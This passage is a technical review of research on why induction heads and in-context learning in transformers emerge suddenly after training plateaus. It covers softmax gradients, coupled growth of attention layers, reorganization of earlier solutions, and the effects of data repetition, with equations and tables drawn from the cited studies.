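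So the earlier model could already turn an attended token into a prediction, and mainly lacked the attention patterns. This fits both conjunctive completion and Reddy's model, in which the classifier develops before the two attention parts. The experiment can't distinguish between them because it covers only the last part of training before the change.

The researchers also chose the 16 heads by how much each one helped on the same prompt, which makes a large recovery more likely. The same model learned to complete different strings at different times, so a sudden jump on one prompt may be part of a more gradual improvement in copying.

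### Small gradients through the softmax

None of this explains why attention is slow to learn. Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, trace the problem to the softmax. If *s* is the score of a position, *A* its share of the attention and τ the number that divides the scores, then

$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial s} = \frac{A(1-A)}{\tau}$$

Attention scores are divided by a temperature τ, normally the square root of the head's dimension. When a position has 1% of the attention, a small change in its score changes its attention only about a twenty-fifth as much as it would at 50%. If an important token receives little attention, the training signal to increase that attention is therefore weak.

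Hoffmann and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens, on images made of two digits and two items of clothing. The network had to name the item at the top right if the digits matched, and the item at the bottom left if they didn't. The loss depended only on the final answer. The networks first learned to recognize clothing and chose between the two items at random. Some later learned to compare the digits, and their accuracy then rose suddenly. A ResNet, a type of image network without attention, learned both steps immediately.

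Before the jump, every layer contained information about each digit, but the network had not combined it to determine whether the digits matched. It attended mostly to the clothing and spread a little attention evenly over the digits. In the first layer, the gradients for the query and key weights were about 3 to 10 times smaller than those for the value weights.

Several changes to the softmax made the jump happen earlier and more reliably. One was NormSoftmax, an existing variant that divides the scores by their standard deviation when this is smaller than τ, which magnifies small differences between scores.

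| Version | Runs that learned to compare the digits | Average epoch of the jump in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, τ = 8 | 7 of 10 | 207.4 |
| Standard, with rescaled gradients | 10 of 10 | 119.4 |
| τ = 1/3 | 10 of 10 | 66.6 |
| NormSoftmax | 10 of 10 | 28.2 |
| NormSoftmax, with τ rising from 1/3 to 8 | 10 of 10 | 17.5 |

In a harder version, the digits and clothing could swap places. The standard network and the one with rescaled gradients each failed in all four runs, while NormSoftmax succeeded in three of four. Rescaling may have failed because most of the gradient came from the clothing, so larger steps mainly improved the part the network had already learned.

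NormSoftmax also helped GPT-2 learn to label handwritten characters from examples in the context, a task closer to induction. GPT-2 reached higher accuracy with NormSoftmax, which also seemed to prevent some runs from failing, though Hoffmann and colleagues used only four random seeds.

The softmax makes plateaus longer, but they can occur without it. Gopalani and Hu left the softmax out of their main network to rule it out as the cause, and the plateau still occurred, though it was longer with a softmax. In Lavie and colleagues' experiments, the network without a softmax also began to use the context earlier, at about 100 training sequences instead of 300. They reported only the runs that reached the best solution, so these numbers don't show how often training gets stuck.

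### Attention has to wait for a useful output

A network gains nothing from attending to the right token until its later weights can use what that token contains. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analyzed this in a model with one attention pattern. The model receives *T* random vectors of *d* numbers each and must learn to output the last one multiplied by a fixed matrix. It has to learn both the matrix and which vector to attend to.

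They reduced the model to two variables. One, *w*, is how closely the learned matrix matches the correct one. The other, Δ*a*, is how much higher the last vector's attention score is than the others'. Both start at zero, and at first they change at the rates

$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx \frac{1+\Delta a}{\sqrt{d}\,T}, \qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt} \approx \frac{w}{\sqrt{d}\,T}$$

The matrix can start to improve by itself, but attention can improve only after the matrix has started to, as with copying and matching in Muşat and colleagues' equations. After that, each speeds up the other. In simulations, the length of the plateau was almost exactly proportional to *T* and to the square root of *d*. If the relevant vector appeared *n* times in the context, the plateau was *n* times shorter.

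So a single attention pattern already involves coupled growth between the attention and the weights that use it, though the two contribute unequally to the delay. With *T* = 512 and *d* = 64, the plateau lasts more than 5,000 units of time. If the model started with the correct matrix, the full equations imply that attention to the right vector would still take about 530 units to reach one half, because it starts at 1/512. If the model started with perfect attention, there would be no plateau, and the loss would halve in about 22 units. This may partly explain why trained attention helped much more than a trained MLP in Gopalani and Hu's experiment, although the equations predict a substantial benefit from either.

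Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) proved in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* that the order of training attention and output weights can matter even more. Their one-head network has to detect whether a particular symbol appears in a string, but isn't told which symbol in advance. If the first gradient step updates attention, starting from uniform attention, then for some symbols no amount of training on the output weights will succeed. This is because the initial output weights contain no information about which symbol matters, so the gradient for attention doesn't either. If the first step updates the output weights instead, a single large step on attention is enough to find the symbol, and further training of the output weights brings the loss as low as desired.

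They also tested a simplified induction task in which the first layer already attended perfectly to the preceding token. Accuracy reached only 26% when they took one training step on attention and then fully trained the output weights. It reached 100% after one step on the output weights followed by one on attention. Even with previous-token attention already in place, then, the network has to learn copying before matching, as in Reddy's model and Muşat and colleagues' equations.

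The order mattered less when a model with four heads had to detect two symbols. Training attention alone gave 94% accuracy, and starting with the output weights gave 93%. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that with several heads, some random output weights favour the right symbols from the start. Language models have far more heads, so they may depend less on this order.

*Breaking through the learning plateaus of in-context learning in Transformer* (2023) separates what the network represents through its weights from what it takes from the context. It finds that long plateaus often coincide with poor representation through the weights, so it also attributes them to something other than attention to the context. This seems compatible with the other results, since attending to a token is of little use if the network represents it badly.

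Gopalani and Hu saw only very brief plateaus when networks learned to copy or reverse a sequence of 16 numbers, though these tasks require attention as precise as the moving-window sum does. A network can learn to output an attended number much more easily than to add two numbers modulo 17. Attention may therefore get a useful signal sooner, which may explain why these attention patterns are easy to learn.

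### More tasks, shorter plateaus

Adding other tasks to training can shorten the plateau considerably. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, trained transformers on lists of inputs and their outputs under a hidden function, which differed from list to list. The network had to infer the function from the earlier pairs and apply it to the next input. The functions included linear functions and products of two or three coordinates.

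The table gives the number of training steps before the network left the plateau on three of the six tasks, averaged over the possible combinations of tasks.

| Tasks trained together | Linear functions | Quadratic functions | Product of two coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,600 | 17,100 | More than 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 13,800 | 9,900 | 26,500 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 5,100 | 6,600 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 2,300 |

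The batch size stayed the same, so each of the six tasks supplied only a sixth of the data. The network therefore saw less than a hundredth as many examples of linear functions before leaving the plateau on that task as it did when trained on linear functions alone.

During the plateau, the network's answers closely matched the best possible answers that don't use the example pairs to infer the function. When it trained on several tasks, it used the pairs only to recognize the type of task. This is another partial solution, and many tasks seem to need the skill it lacks. Kim and colleagues saved networks as they left the plateau on one task and then trained them on another, and the second plateau was usually shorter. They suggest that the tasks share a structure that is hard to learn, and that training on different tasks makes it easier to find.

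That structure isn't simply an induction head. Kim and colleagues first trained networks on a retrieval task that an induction head solves, but this didn't significantly shorten the plateaus on the other tasks. They point out that induction may not be useful for those tasks. Their results therefore don't show that varied training data makes induction heads form sooner. In an exception to the general pattern, mixing in sequences generated by random automata shortened the plateaus on the other tasks but not on the automata task itself.

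Mamba and Hyena, two architectures that don't use standard attention, also showed plateaus, which became shorter with more tasks. So slow learning of attention can't fully explain why in-context learning plateaus.

### What a circuit with several parts adds

A sudden drop after a plateau is not by itself evidence that two heads had to develop together, since a single attention pattern can produce one. Most of the causes found so far are general:

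| Cause | Where it applies | What shortened the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Small gradients through the softmax | Any softmax attention pattern | A lower temperature or NormSoftmax |
| Output weights that can't yet use the right token | Any attention pattern | Training the output weights first |
| Few relevant tokens in a long context | Any attention pattern | Raising attention to the correct positions |
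| A skill shared by several in-context tasks | Networks with or without standard attention | Training on several tasks |
| Attention patterns that depend on each other | Circuits such as induction | Supplying one of the patterns or heads |

The last cause is specific to circuits with several parts. One sign of it is how fast the plateau grows with the length of the context. Zucchet and colleagues trained transformers on a list of pairs followed by the first item of one pair, and the network had to give the second. An induction circuit solves this task. The time until accuracy reached 5% followed

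$$T_{\text{plateau}} = 0.55\,N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\,N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$$

where $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the size of the vocabulary. Doubling the number of pairs made the plateau about 4.8 times as long. In their standard transformer for the task with one relevant vector, doubling the length of the input made it only about 1.7 times as long.

Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the growth is steeper because the model must learn two attention patterns together, each of which adds to the exponent. The two patterns did appear in a single transition. The explanation also fits well with Muşat and colleagues' equations, in which perfect previous-token attention reduces the plateau's growth from *N*² to *N*. But the two transformers differed in their tasks and architecture, and Zucchet and colleagues found that such differences change the exponents. A more direct test would be to clamp the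 first layer's attention in the pair task and check whether the exponent falls by about one.

A plateau can also remain when the output weights are not a bottleneck. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a simplified two-layer model with one number for previous-token attention and one for matching. The paper assumes that the output weights are already at their best values for every combination of the two numbers. The loss is nearly flat when both numbers are close to zero and drops steeply once both are around 1. The interaction between the two attention layers is therefore enough to produce a plateau and a sudden drop in this model.

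Having several parts to learn also gives the network intermediate solutions where training can slow down. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) shows that solutions that use fewer preceding tokens than the task requires are nearly stationary points, where the gradient is close to zero. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) similarly describes training moving from one saddle point to the next as a network learns to use several earlier positions of unequal importance. In these cases, the network stays on the plateau because it already has a workable solution that small changes barely improve.

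## Experiments on simpler solutions and reused parts

In a reorganization, the network replaces or reuses an older solution at the transition. The best evidence for this comes from tasks simple enough that researchers know the weaker solutions in advance and can check which one the network is using.

### Single tokens first, then pairs

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on 100-token sequences from Markov chains, mostly with two or three possible tokens. Each sequence came from a new chain with random transition probabilities, so the network had to estimate those probabilities from the sequence.

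The best estimate counts pairs. Suppose the sequence contains $N_i$ transitions from the current token *i*, of which $c_{ij}$ led to token *j*. With *k* possible tokens, the probability that *j* comes next is

$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

If there are three possible tokens and B has followed A six times out of ten, the best estimate of the probability that B follows the next A is 7/13, or 54%. An induction head can count these cases by attending equally to every token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, then averaging those tokens to get their frequencies. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head. A cruder method is to count how often each token has appeared, regardless of the current token.

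The networks learned in stages. They first gave every token the same probability. The loss then fell quickly to the level of single-token counting and improved only slightly for a long time, until a second quick drop brought it close to the best possible value. The researchers also measured how far the networks' predictions were from those of each method. The predictions were closest to single-token counting during the plateau, then moved away from it and toward pair counting at the second drop. One-layer networks never improved on single-token counting, even with eight times as much training.

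When each token depended on the previous two, a network with three heads per layer went through four stages: uniform guessing, then predictions based on single tokens, then pairs, then triples.

### Does the simpler solution cause the delay?

Single-token counting coincides with the plateau. To test whether it causes the plateau, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on a range of two-token chains. These ranged from chains where single-token counting was the best possible method to chains where both tokens were always about equally common, so counting them was no better than guessing. The researchers then tested every network on the original data. Networks trained without a useful single-token solution learned pair counting much faster and had no long plateau.

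The faster learning on symmetric chains is the most direct evidence that an earlier solution delays the induction circuit, but changing the data also changed how much the circuit could lower the loss. Given a long sequence, pair counting lowers the loss by only about 0.08 nats compared with single-token counting in the original two-token chains, but by about 0.19 nats in perfectly symmetric chains, where each token is as likely to repeat as the other. The networks may therefore have learned faster because pair counting lowered the loss more than twice as much. Edelman and colleagues say only that the simpler solution may delay the final one.

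Their mathematical analysis gives a more specific reason to blame it. In their simplified model, one set of weights determines how far back the first layer looks, and another determines which tokens the second layer matches. The weights within each set start equal. The first gradient step strengthens correct matches about four times as much as incorrect ones, but it pushes the first layer toward the current token instead of the preceding one. If the second layer still barely distinguishes between tokens, a first layer that looks at the current token makes the model count single tokens. The preceding token gets the largest weight only after the second step, once matching has begun. In symmetric chains, the strong initial push toward the current token disappears.

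So the simpler solution can pull the first layer in the wrong direction. However, the simplified model spent little or no time on single-token counting during training, so it reproduces the proposed cause of the plateau better than it reproduces the plateau itself.

### How single-token counting can help

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* studies almost the same task and finds that the simpler solution also helps the circuit start to form. In its simplified transformer, the prediction is a weighted mixture of four terms: the current token, the first layer's average over the sequence, the second layer's average, and the second layer's average of the first layer's averages. During the plateau, the current token has no weight and the other three terms have a weight of one third each. Because attention is uniform, all three are equivalent to counting single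 tokens. The final solution uses only the second layer's average.

The first layer's average still matters for how the circuit forms. In a random Markov chain, the token after "A B" is slightly more likely than usual to be "A", because some chains tend to go back and forth. The first layer can therefore improve its own prediction a little by attending to the preceding token. The second layer has a similar small incentive to start matching. Near the plateau, for sequences of length *N*, the strengths of previous-token attention, δ, and matching, β, grow at approximately

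$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,\ln N}{3N}$$

where *F* and *I* are constants that depend on the chains. Without these two small terms, the plateau would be a saddle point from which training might move in the wrong direction.

The researchers tested this by randomly redrawing the second-to-last token of each sequence, which removed the first layer's clue. Matching still grew in proportion to training time, but previous-token attention now grew with the square of training time, because it became useful only as matching developed. In the original task, therefore, the previous-token head begins to grow because it helps a solution that the network later drops, and its growth then becomes coupled with that of matching.

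### Replacement or extension?

The full network in the same study had MLPs, and its plateau solution worked quite differently from its final one. During the plateau, the first attention layer averaged over nearly the whole sequence, and the first MLP turned this average into a prediction. At the transition, the first layer's attention narrowed sharply to the preceding token, and the second layer began to match. The reorganization account predicts this kind of change in the first layer's role.

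Later stages of training may add to an earlier solution instead of replacing it. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* builds a two-layer network that matches several preceding tokens, with one first-layer head for each. Switching off some of those heads gives a network that matches fewer tokens. A network could then move from pairs to triples by starting to use one more head while the others keep working.

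The same paper explains why the gradient gives the network so little help in finding that head. The gradient for a weight is the prediction error times the weight's effect on the prediction, averaged over the data. If the network already makes the best possible predictions from the last token alone, and the effect of changing any weight also depends only on that token, the errors cancel out on average and the gradient doesn't favor looking further back. In the paper's construction, the cancellation is exact only for infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights, so real networks eventually leave this solution. Here the older solution causes a plateau, but the network doesn't have to undo it to learn the new one.

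### In-context learning that fades

The clearest case of a network reusing parts comes from *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, a later study by much of the group that did the clamping experiments. It uses a similar network and a similar task with two labelled characters. But it has 12,800 classes of characters with 20 images each, and every class keeps the same label throughout training. One of the two labelled characters always belongs to the same class as the query, the image to be labelled. The network can therefore read the answer from the context or learn it in its weights.

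The researchers used four tests to tell the strategies apart:

| Test | Context | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | An example of the query's class, with the usual labels replaced by 0 and 1 | Whether the network uses the pairing in the context |
| In-weights | Neither the query's class nor its label | Whether it can recall the label unaided |
| Hybrid | The query's usual label, next to an image of another class | Whether it can pick out the usual label when it sees it |
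| Flip | Both classes, with their usual labels swapped | 100% if it follows the context, 0% if it follows the usual labels |

For all but the in-weights test, they compared only the two labels in the context, so guessing would give 50%.

In-context learning appeared first and then faded. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network could use both the in-context strategy and a hybrid one, and the flip test showed it shifting from the first to the second. The network barely learned to recall labels unaided. Even after a much longer run, it scored only 0.08% on the in-weights test, where chance is 0.008%, but 98.7% on the hybrid test.

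The paper calls the final strategy context-constrained in-weights learning. A second-layer head attends to the label that the query's class had during training, regardless of which image that label is next to, and copies the label to the output. This is the kind of skip-trigram that Elhage and colleagues found in one-layer models, and a one-layer network learned it just as well. In the two-layer network, however, the second layer relied heavily on the first. Removing the first layer's contribution to either the second layer's keys or its values reduced accuracy on the hybrid test to less than 60%.

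### The same second layer with a new first layer

During the in-context phase, the two layers formed an induction circuit, with first-layer heads attending from each label to the image before it. As the hybrid strategy took over, these heads switched to attending to the label itself. The researchers think the heads learned to translate each label into a typical image of its class, though they couldn't confirm this directly. If the heads did learn this, the second layer could still match the query against an image, but one that came from the weights instead of the context.

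Researchers located the change by swapping weights between checkpoints. In one experiment, they replaced the second layer and output weights of every checkpoint with those from the end of training. After the initial plateau, the combined networks behaved almost exactly like the originals, including the rise and fall of in-context learning. In the reverse experiment, they combined the embedding and first layer from one checkpoint with the later halves of subsequent checkpoints. The balance between strategies hardly changed after that point.

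These swaps are stronger evidence than similar attention patterns would be, because they show that the trained parts are interchangeable. The induction heads kept matching and copying after in-context learning faded, but the first layer gave them different information to match. Counting induction heads only by their attention to the in-context answer would have wrongly suggested that they had disappeared.

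### Why the temporary strategy appears at all

The model learns the in-context strategy first, which is odd because the hybrid strategy eventually replaces it. The researchers' explanation is that learning the hybrid strategy also trains the second layer that in-context learning needs.

On sequences that only the in-context strategy could solve, the network had difficulty leaving the plateau unless it was given the trained second layer from the original run. So the in-context strategy was, surprisingly, easier to learn when another strategy was also possible.

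But the original run had gone through an in-context phase, which might have shaped its second layer. The researchers therefore trained another network only on sequences that the hybrid strategy could solve, and used its second layer instead. In-context learning emerged with layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Earlier layers were not yet useful, and later ones had probably become too specialized.

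This shows that learning the hybrid strategy can produce a second layer suitable for induction. It doesn't fully explain the timing, because in-context learning was already established by about 3 million sequences in the original run. The second layer probably developed faster there because both strategies were training it.

The hybrid strategy could develop without help from in-context learning. When the researchers prevented the first layer from attending to the preceding token, in-context learning never appeared, but the hybrid strategy developed on nearly the same schedule. They also checked whether in-context learning appeared only because some heads happened to start close to the right solution. Removing the three previous-token heads from the start of training delayed in-context learning only slightly, because other heads took over their role.

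These experiments are at least as consistent with coupled growth as with reorganization. Supplying a trained second layer shortens the plateau, as in the clamping experiments, and the hybrid strategy is just another way to train that layer. The reorganization comes afterwards, when the first layer changes its role.

### A model with a shared part

The researchers extended their earlier model, in which three vectors had to be learned together, by adding a fourth:

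$$L = \left(\lVert a^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - a \otimes b \otimes c \rVert^2 + \mu\right) \lVert d^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - d \otimes b \otimes c \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert a \otimes d \rVert^2$$

The product $a \otimes b \otimes c$ contains every product of one entry from each vector. Asterisks again mark target values. $b$ and $c$ represent the shared second layer. $a$ represents a first layer that attends to the preceding token, and the vector $d$ represents a first layer that attends to the label itself.

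The loss multiplies the first two factors, so it is small if either strategy works well. The constant μ keeps the first factor above zero, which gives the in-context strategy a slight permanent disadvantage. The last term penalizes keeping both *a* and *d*. The researchers also gave *d* 160 entries and the other vectors 20 each, which made *d* slower to learn.

In simulations, the in-context strategy formed first, and *a* then shrank back to zero as *d* slowly improved. The hybrid strategy also got briefly worse as the in-context strategy neared completion, and the researchers found a similar dip when they looked again at the real network's loss. That match is encouraging because they had not built the model to produce it. They had largely built in everything else by choosing which parts the strategies shared, which strategy was faster and which would win.

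The model also predicts that the in-context strategy should last if μ is zero, that is, if it works as well as its rival. In the original task, the in-context strategy had to match the query with a different image of the same character, while the hybrid strategy could rely on a fixed label. Using the identical image in the context removed this disadvantage, and in-context learning persisted. With this change, in-context learning also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer transformer with MLPs, although even on the original task it had not faded completely in that network by the end of training.

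The results depend on details of the setup. Two-layer networks developed in-context learning only with learned position embeddings, not with rotary or fixed sinusoidal ones. In-context learning didn't appear with 1,600 classes and five images of each. In one setup with MLPs, it faded and then returned.

### Fading without shared parts

In-context learning can also fade when the two strategies share no parts. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, used a one-layer transformer that received each item and its label as a single token, so it didn't need a previous-token head. Their simplified version adds two separate predictions, one from attention using the context and one from an MLP using memory.

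The MLP and attention affect each other only through the loss. Once the MLP has memorized the labels, attention receives little gradient, and once attention works, the MLP learns much more slowly. The strategy that appears first therefore depends on which part learns faster. Memorizing more items takes longer, so above a certain number of items the network learns to use the context before it can memorize them. The theory predicts that this number grows as the context length to the power 1.43, and the measured exponent in the full transformer was 1.41.

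In-context learning later faded when Nguyen and Reddy penalized large attention weights more heavily than large MLP weights. The MLP keeps memorizing slowly, and eventually the small benefit from attention no longer outweighs the penalty.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* reports that whether a network forms an induction head depends on how many Markov chains are in its limited training set. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network moves from counting single tokens to memorizing the chains and never forms an induction head. With more chains, it forms one but may later memorize the chains. The time before memorization rises steeply with the number of chains. The researchers estimate that it becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains, so the induction head should last above that number.

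Experiments confirmed that the lower limit depends on how quickly the network learns the induction circuit relative to how quickly it memorizes. Slowing the learning of previous-token attention roughly doubled the limit. Giving the network each chain's identity, which made memorizing easier, raised it about tenfold. Slower learning of the induction circuit or faster memorization can therefore prevent the transition entirely.

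When these networks memorized the chains, the first layer still attended to the preceding token, but the second layer stopped matching and instead averaged information about all the pairs in the sequence to identify the chain. An MLP then supplied that chain's transition probabilities. In the character task, the networks kept the second layer's role instead. Which part survives seems to depend on which one the network's final strategy can use.

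Fading alone is poor evidence that circuits reorganize. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports fading in a one-layer transformer that never learned induction heads. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) reports the same pattern in kernel regression, which combines fixed features and can't form circuits. The task was to infer a linear function from examples in the context. As the amount of training data grew, the method first learned simple statistics of the training functions, which also worked for new functions. It then learned finer details that pulled its predictions toward the functions it had already seen.

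Turnbull and Simon's theory describes what happens as the amount of data grows, not as training proceeds, and it doesn't involve copying. But it shows that an older ability can fade without a competing circuit breaking it down. The weight-swapping experiments are more convincing because they identify which part changed.

### A harder task with several transitions

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, studied a task in which the network couldn't copy the answer. They used 64 classes of items and three ways of assigning labels to them. Each context showed four items with labels from one of these assignments, followed by a different item. The network had to work out which assignment was in use and give the new item's label from memory.

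Their network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by an MLP. Its accuracy rose in three jumps, and its attention changed at each one:

| Phase | Accuracy | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | The query attends to itself | The query attends to itself |
| 2 | About 75% | The query attends to the labels | The query attends to itself |
| 3 | 100% | Each label attends to the item before it | The query attends to the labels |

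In phase 1, the network had learned which labels an item could have but did not identify which of three assignments applied. The final circuit uses the same kind of previous-token attention as an induction circuit, but its second layer combines the pairs to identify the assignment instead of copying a label.

The middle phase is more surprising, because the network used the labels without knowing which items they belonged to. Minegishi and colleagues explained this with a simpler version that had two assignments and a different label for every class. An item then has two possible labels. If one of them already appears in the context, it belongs to another item, so the other must be correct. With *K* classes and four examples, this happens with probability 4/(*K* − 1), which gives an accuracy of

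$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

or 79% for eight classes and 56% for 32. Networks restricted to this circuit came very close to the predicted values.

The final jump required at least the second layer to change function, because the query's attention shifted from itself to the labels. The evidence for a change in the first layer is less clear, because its attention was measured at the query in phase 2 and at the labels in phase 3. One head can produce both patterns, so a rise in the phase 3 pattern doesn't show that the phase 2 pattern stopped.

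The earlier circuits weren't necessary steps. When items of the same class varied more, or when some classes were much more common than others, the network skipped one or both of the first two phases. With 128 or more classes, the middle phase also disappeared, although it may just have been hard to see because its accuracy would have been so close to that of phase 1.

Having more heads reduced the need to replace earlier attention patterns. With two heads per layer, one head settled into the phase 1 pattern while the other developed the final pattern, and accuracy rose more smoothly. The second head's attention still changed abruptly around step 30,000, when the head briefly resembled the phase 2 circuit. Some of the reorganization in small networks may therefore happen only because a single head has to perform each function in turn. The abrupt change also shows that the loss curve can be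 smooth even when the network changes suddenly inside.

### Does reorganization explain the first transition?

Much of this evidence concerns what happens after an induction circuit has formed. The clearest example is the character task, where the first layer switched roles only once in-context learning was already working. The head turnover that Xu found in language models also happened after the circuit had formed. Neither finding explains why the circuit appeared suddenly.

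The tasks also make rival strategies unusually easy to find, because researchers chose fixed labels, limited sets of chains or several label assignments so that networks could solve the problem in more than one way. In Minegishi and colleagues' setup, the network went through only one transition when there was a single label assignment and the answer was always available to copy. Muşat and colleagues' network still changed suddenly with almost no older solution to reorganize, so a sudden change doesn't require reorganization.

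The objection is weaker for language models, because ordinary text does allow rival strategies. Musat and colleagues showed that stored associations can slow the growth of an induction circuit, and that possible circuits can compete from the start of training. But language models have many heads, so a new circuit can often form without taking over the old one's parts.

The single-token stage in Markov chains remains the strongest evidence for reorganization at the transition itself, since the network has a simpler solution, appears to be delayed by it, and then changes the first layer's role. But this transition also involves coupled growth, because the old solution only starts the development of the previous-token head, which then grows together with matching.

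A more direct test would leave the data unchanged and add the single-token prediction to the network's output from the start, so its heads wouldn't have to produce it. If the old solution delays the circuit by occupying the first layer, the transition should come earlier. If the main obstacle is that matching and previous-token attention are both weak, the plateau should last about as long. It could also last longer, because the first layer would get less early training to attend to the preceding token.

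## Experiments and measurements on the training data

Induction heads might form suddenly because one training batch happens to contain documents that end the plateau. Or the text might have much the same effect on the weights throughout training, without visibly changing the model's behavior until enough of that effect has built up. To find out, researchers have varied how repetitive the text is, predicted when induction heads appear, and traced them back to individual documents.

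### Data that rewards using the context

Early evidence came from an image-labelling experiment in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022). Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by one more character to label. Each class of character kept its label throughout training, so the models could use either in-context or in-weights learning to label the last character.

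Some sequences were "bursty", meaning the class of the final character appeared three times in the context. A second class also appeared three times, so the network could not succeed by repeating the most common label. In the other sequences the characters were random, and the context rarely contained the answer.

Networks trained on more bursty sequences became better at in-context learning and worse at in-weights learning. Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, which made each class rarer, had the same effect. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many classes. Ordinary text has both properties, since an unusual name tends to occur several times in one document and then not again for a long time.

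Most of the networks did well at either learning classes in their weights or using the context, but not both. Networks did well at both when a few classes in the training data were common and most were rare, with a class's frequency roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Word frequencies in natural languages follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law. These networks learned the common classes in their weights and used the context for the rest.

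Chan and colleagues didn't examine attention heads, and their tests measured which strategy a network preferred when both had worked in training. Their results therefore explain why in-context learning appears at all, but not why it appears suddenly. (Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments later linked the numbers of classes and labels to separate parts of the circuit.)

### How much repetition is enough?

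Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, replaced burstiness with two measures that apply to any text:

- *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the context.
- *Reliability* is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before.

In "Zarn Vole Mip Zarn Vole Teck", two of the six tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 1/3. The second "Zarn" is followed by "Vole" again, but the second "Vole" is followed by "Teck" instead of "Mip", so the reliability is 1/2.

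The researchers generated text from the word-pair statistics of web pages and imposed chosen values of both measures on the second half of each 64-token sequence. They trained 60 small models, one for each combination, and recorded the highest prefix-matching score of any head. Induction heads formed only above a fairly clear boundary, which the researchers fitted as

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

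If 10% of tokens are repeats, about 37% of them must have the same continuation as before. If only 1% are repeats, the figure is 89%.

Reliability mattered more than frequency. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.5, but not at a frequency of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.1, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs. This makes sense because at a reliability of 0.1, a head that copies the earlier continuation is wrong nine times out of ten.

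The boundary doesn't fit real text well. In 64-token pieces of the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, the average frequency was 17% and the average reliability was 7%, but the formula requires about 30%. Models trained on these pieces still formed induction heads, probably because repetition in real text is uneven. Many pieces have no repeated pairs and a few have a lot, so the average doesn't represent either group. The generated text also used a smaller vocabulary, which may have moved the boundary.

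Repetition did not always produce induction heads in artificial text. When each token was generated independently of the one before it, no head learned to attend to the right position, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. The models still showed some copying on other measures, which Aoyama and colleagues could not explain. Zipf's law made a difference only near the boundary between settings where induction heads formed and settings where they did not. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, they formed only in text that followed Zipf's law and also had groups of tokens with similar continuations.

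### A formula for the time of the transition

Aoyama and colleagues dated the transition by fitting three connected straight lines to the curve of the best head's prefix-matching score. They defined the emergence point as where the first line meets the second, so it marks the end of the flat stretch rather than the moment when a head passes some threshold.

They compared 35 models, most of which they had trained themselves on a billion tokens of web text. The largest was a Pythia model with about 7 billion parameters. The number of updates before the emergence point was approximately

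$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where *B* is the number of sequences in a batch and *C* is the number of tokens in each sequence. For the Pythia models, which use 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, this gives about 400 updates, or a little over 0.8 billion tokens. Model size did not improve the prediction. When the researchers fitted the formula to four fifths of the models and tested it on the rest, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the logarithm of *U*.

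The exponents imply that doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates before the transition by about 23%, so the model reads 55% more text before it occurs. The transition therefore does not require a fixed number of updates. It does not require a fixed amount of text either, since doubling the batch size would then halve the number of updates.

Noise in the gradients may explain the value of the exponent. Averaging over a larger batch reduces the noise in proportion to the square root of *B*. With Adam, useful progress per update would then grow with the square root of *B* as long as noise dominates, which predicts an exponent of 0.5. The main fit gave 0.37, but when the researchers repeated six of the configurations with three random seeds, the average was 0.47.

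With longer contexts, the transition also came after fewer updates, whereas in Muşat and colleagues' equations the time to the transition grows with the square of the number of pairs. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar contrast with Zucchet and colleagues' task of recalling pairs. They suggest that a longer context mainly provides more tokens per update and more repeated pairs in ordinary text, while in the recall task it mainly makes the right token harder to find. They also saw inconclusive signs that the transition comes later again at very long contexts.

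Another experiment kept the batch and context sizes fixed and varied the share of text pieces that contained at least one repeated pair. With more repetition, the prefix-matching score rose more steeply and ended higher, but it didn't start to rise significantly earlier. This doesn't fit well with coupled growth, which predicts that a weaker training signal lengthens the plateau as well as slowing the rise. But the evidence is weak. There were only a few runs, and the correlation between repetition and the emergence point was −0.64, in the direction of earlier emergence with more repetition. Models with 64-token contexts reached the emergence point after roughly 20 million tokens, when checkpoints were 10 million tokens apart, so a modest shift would have been hard to detect.

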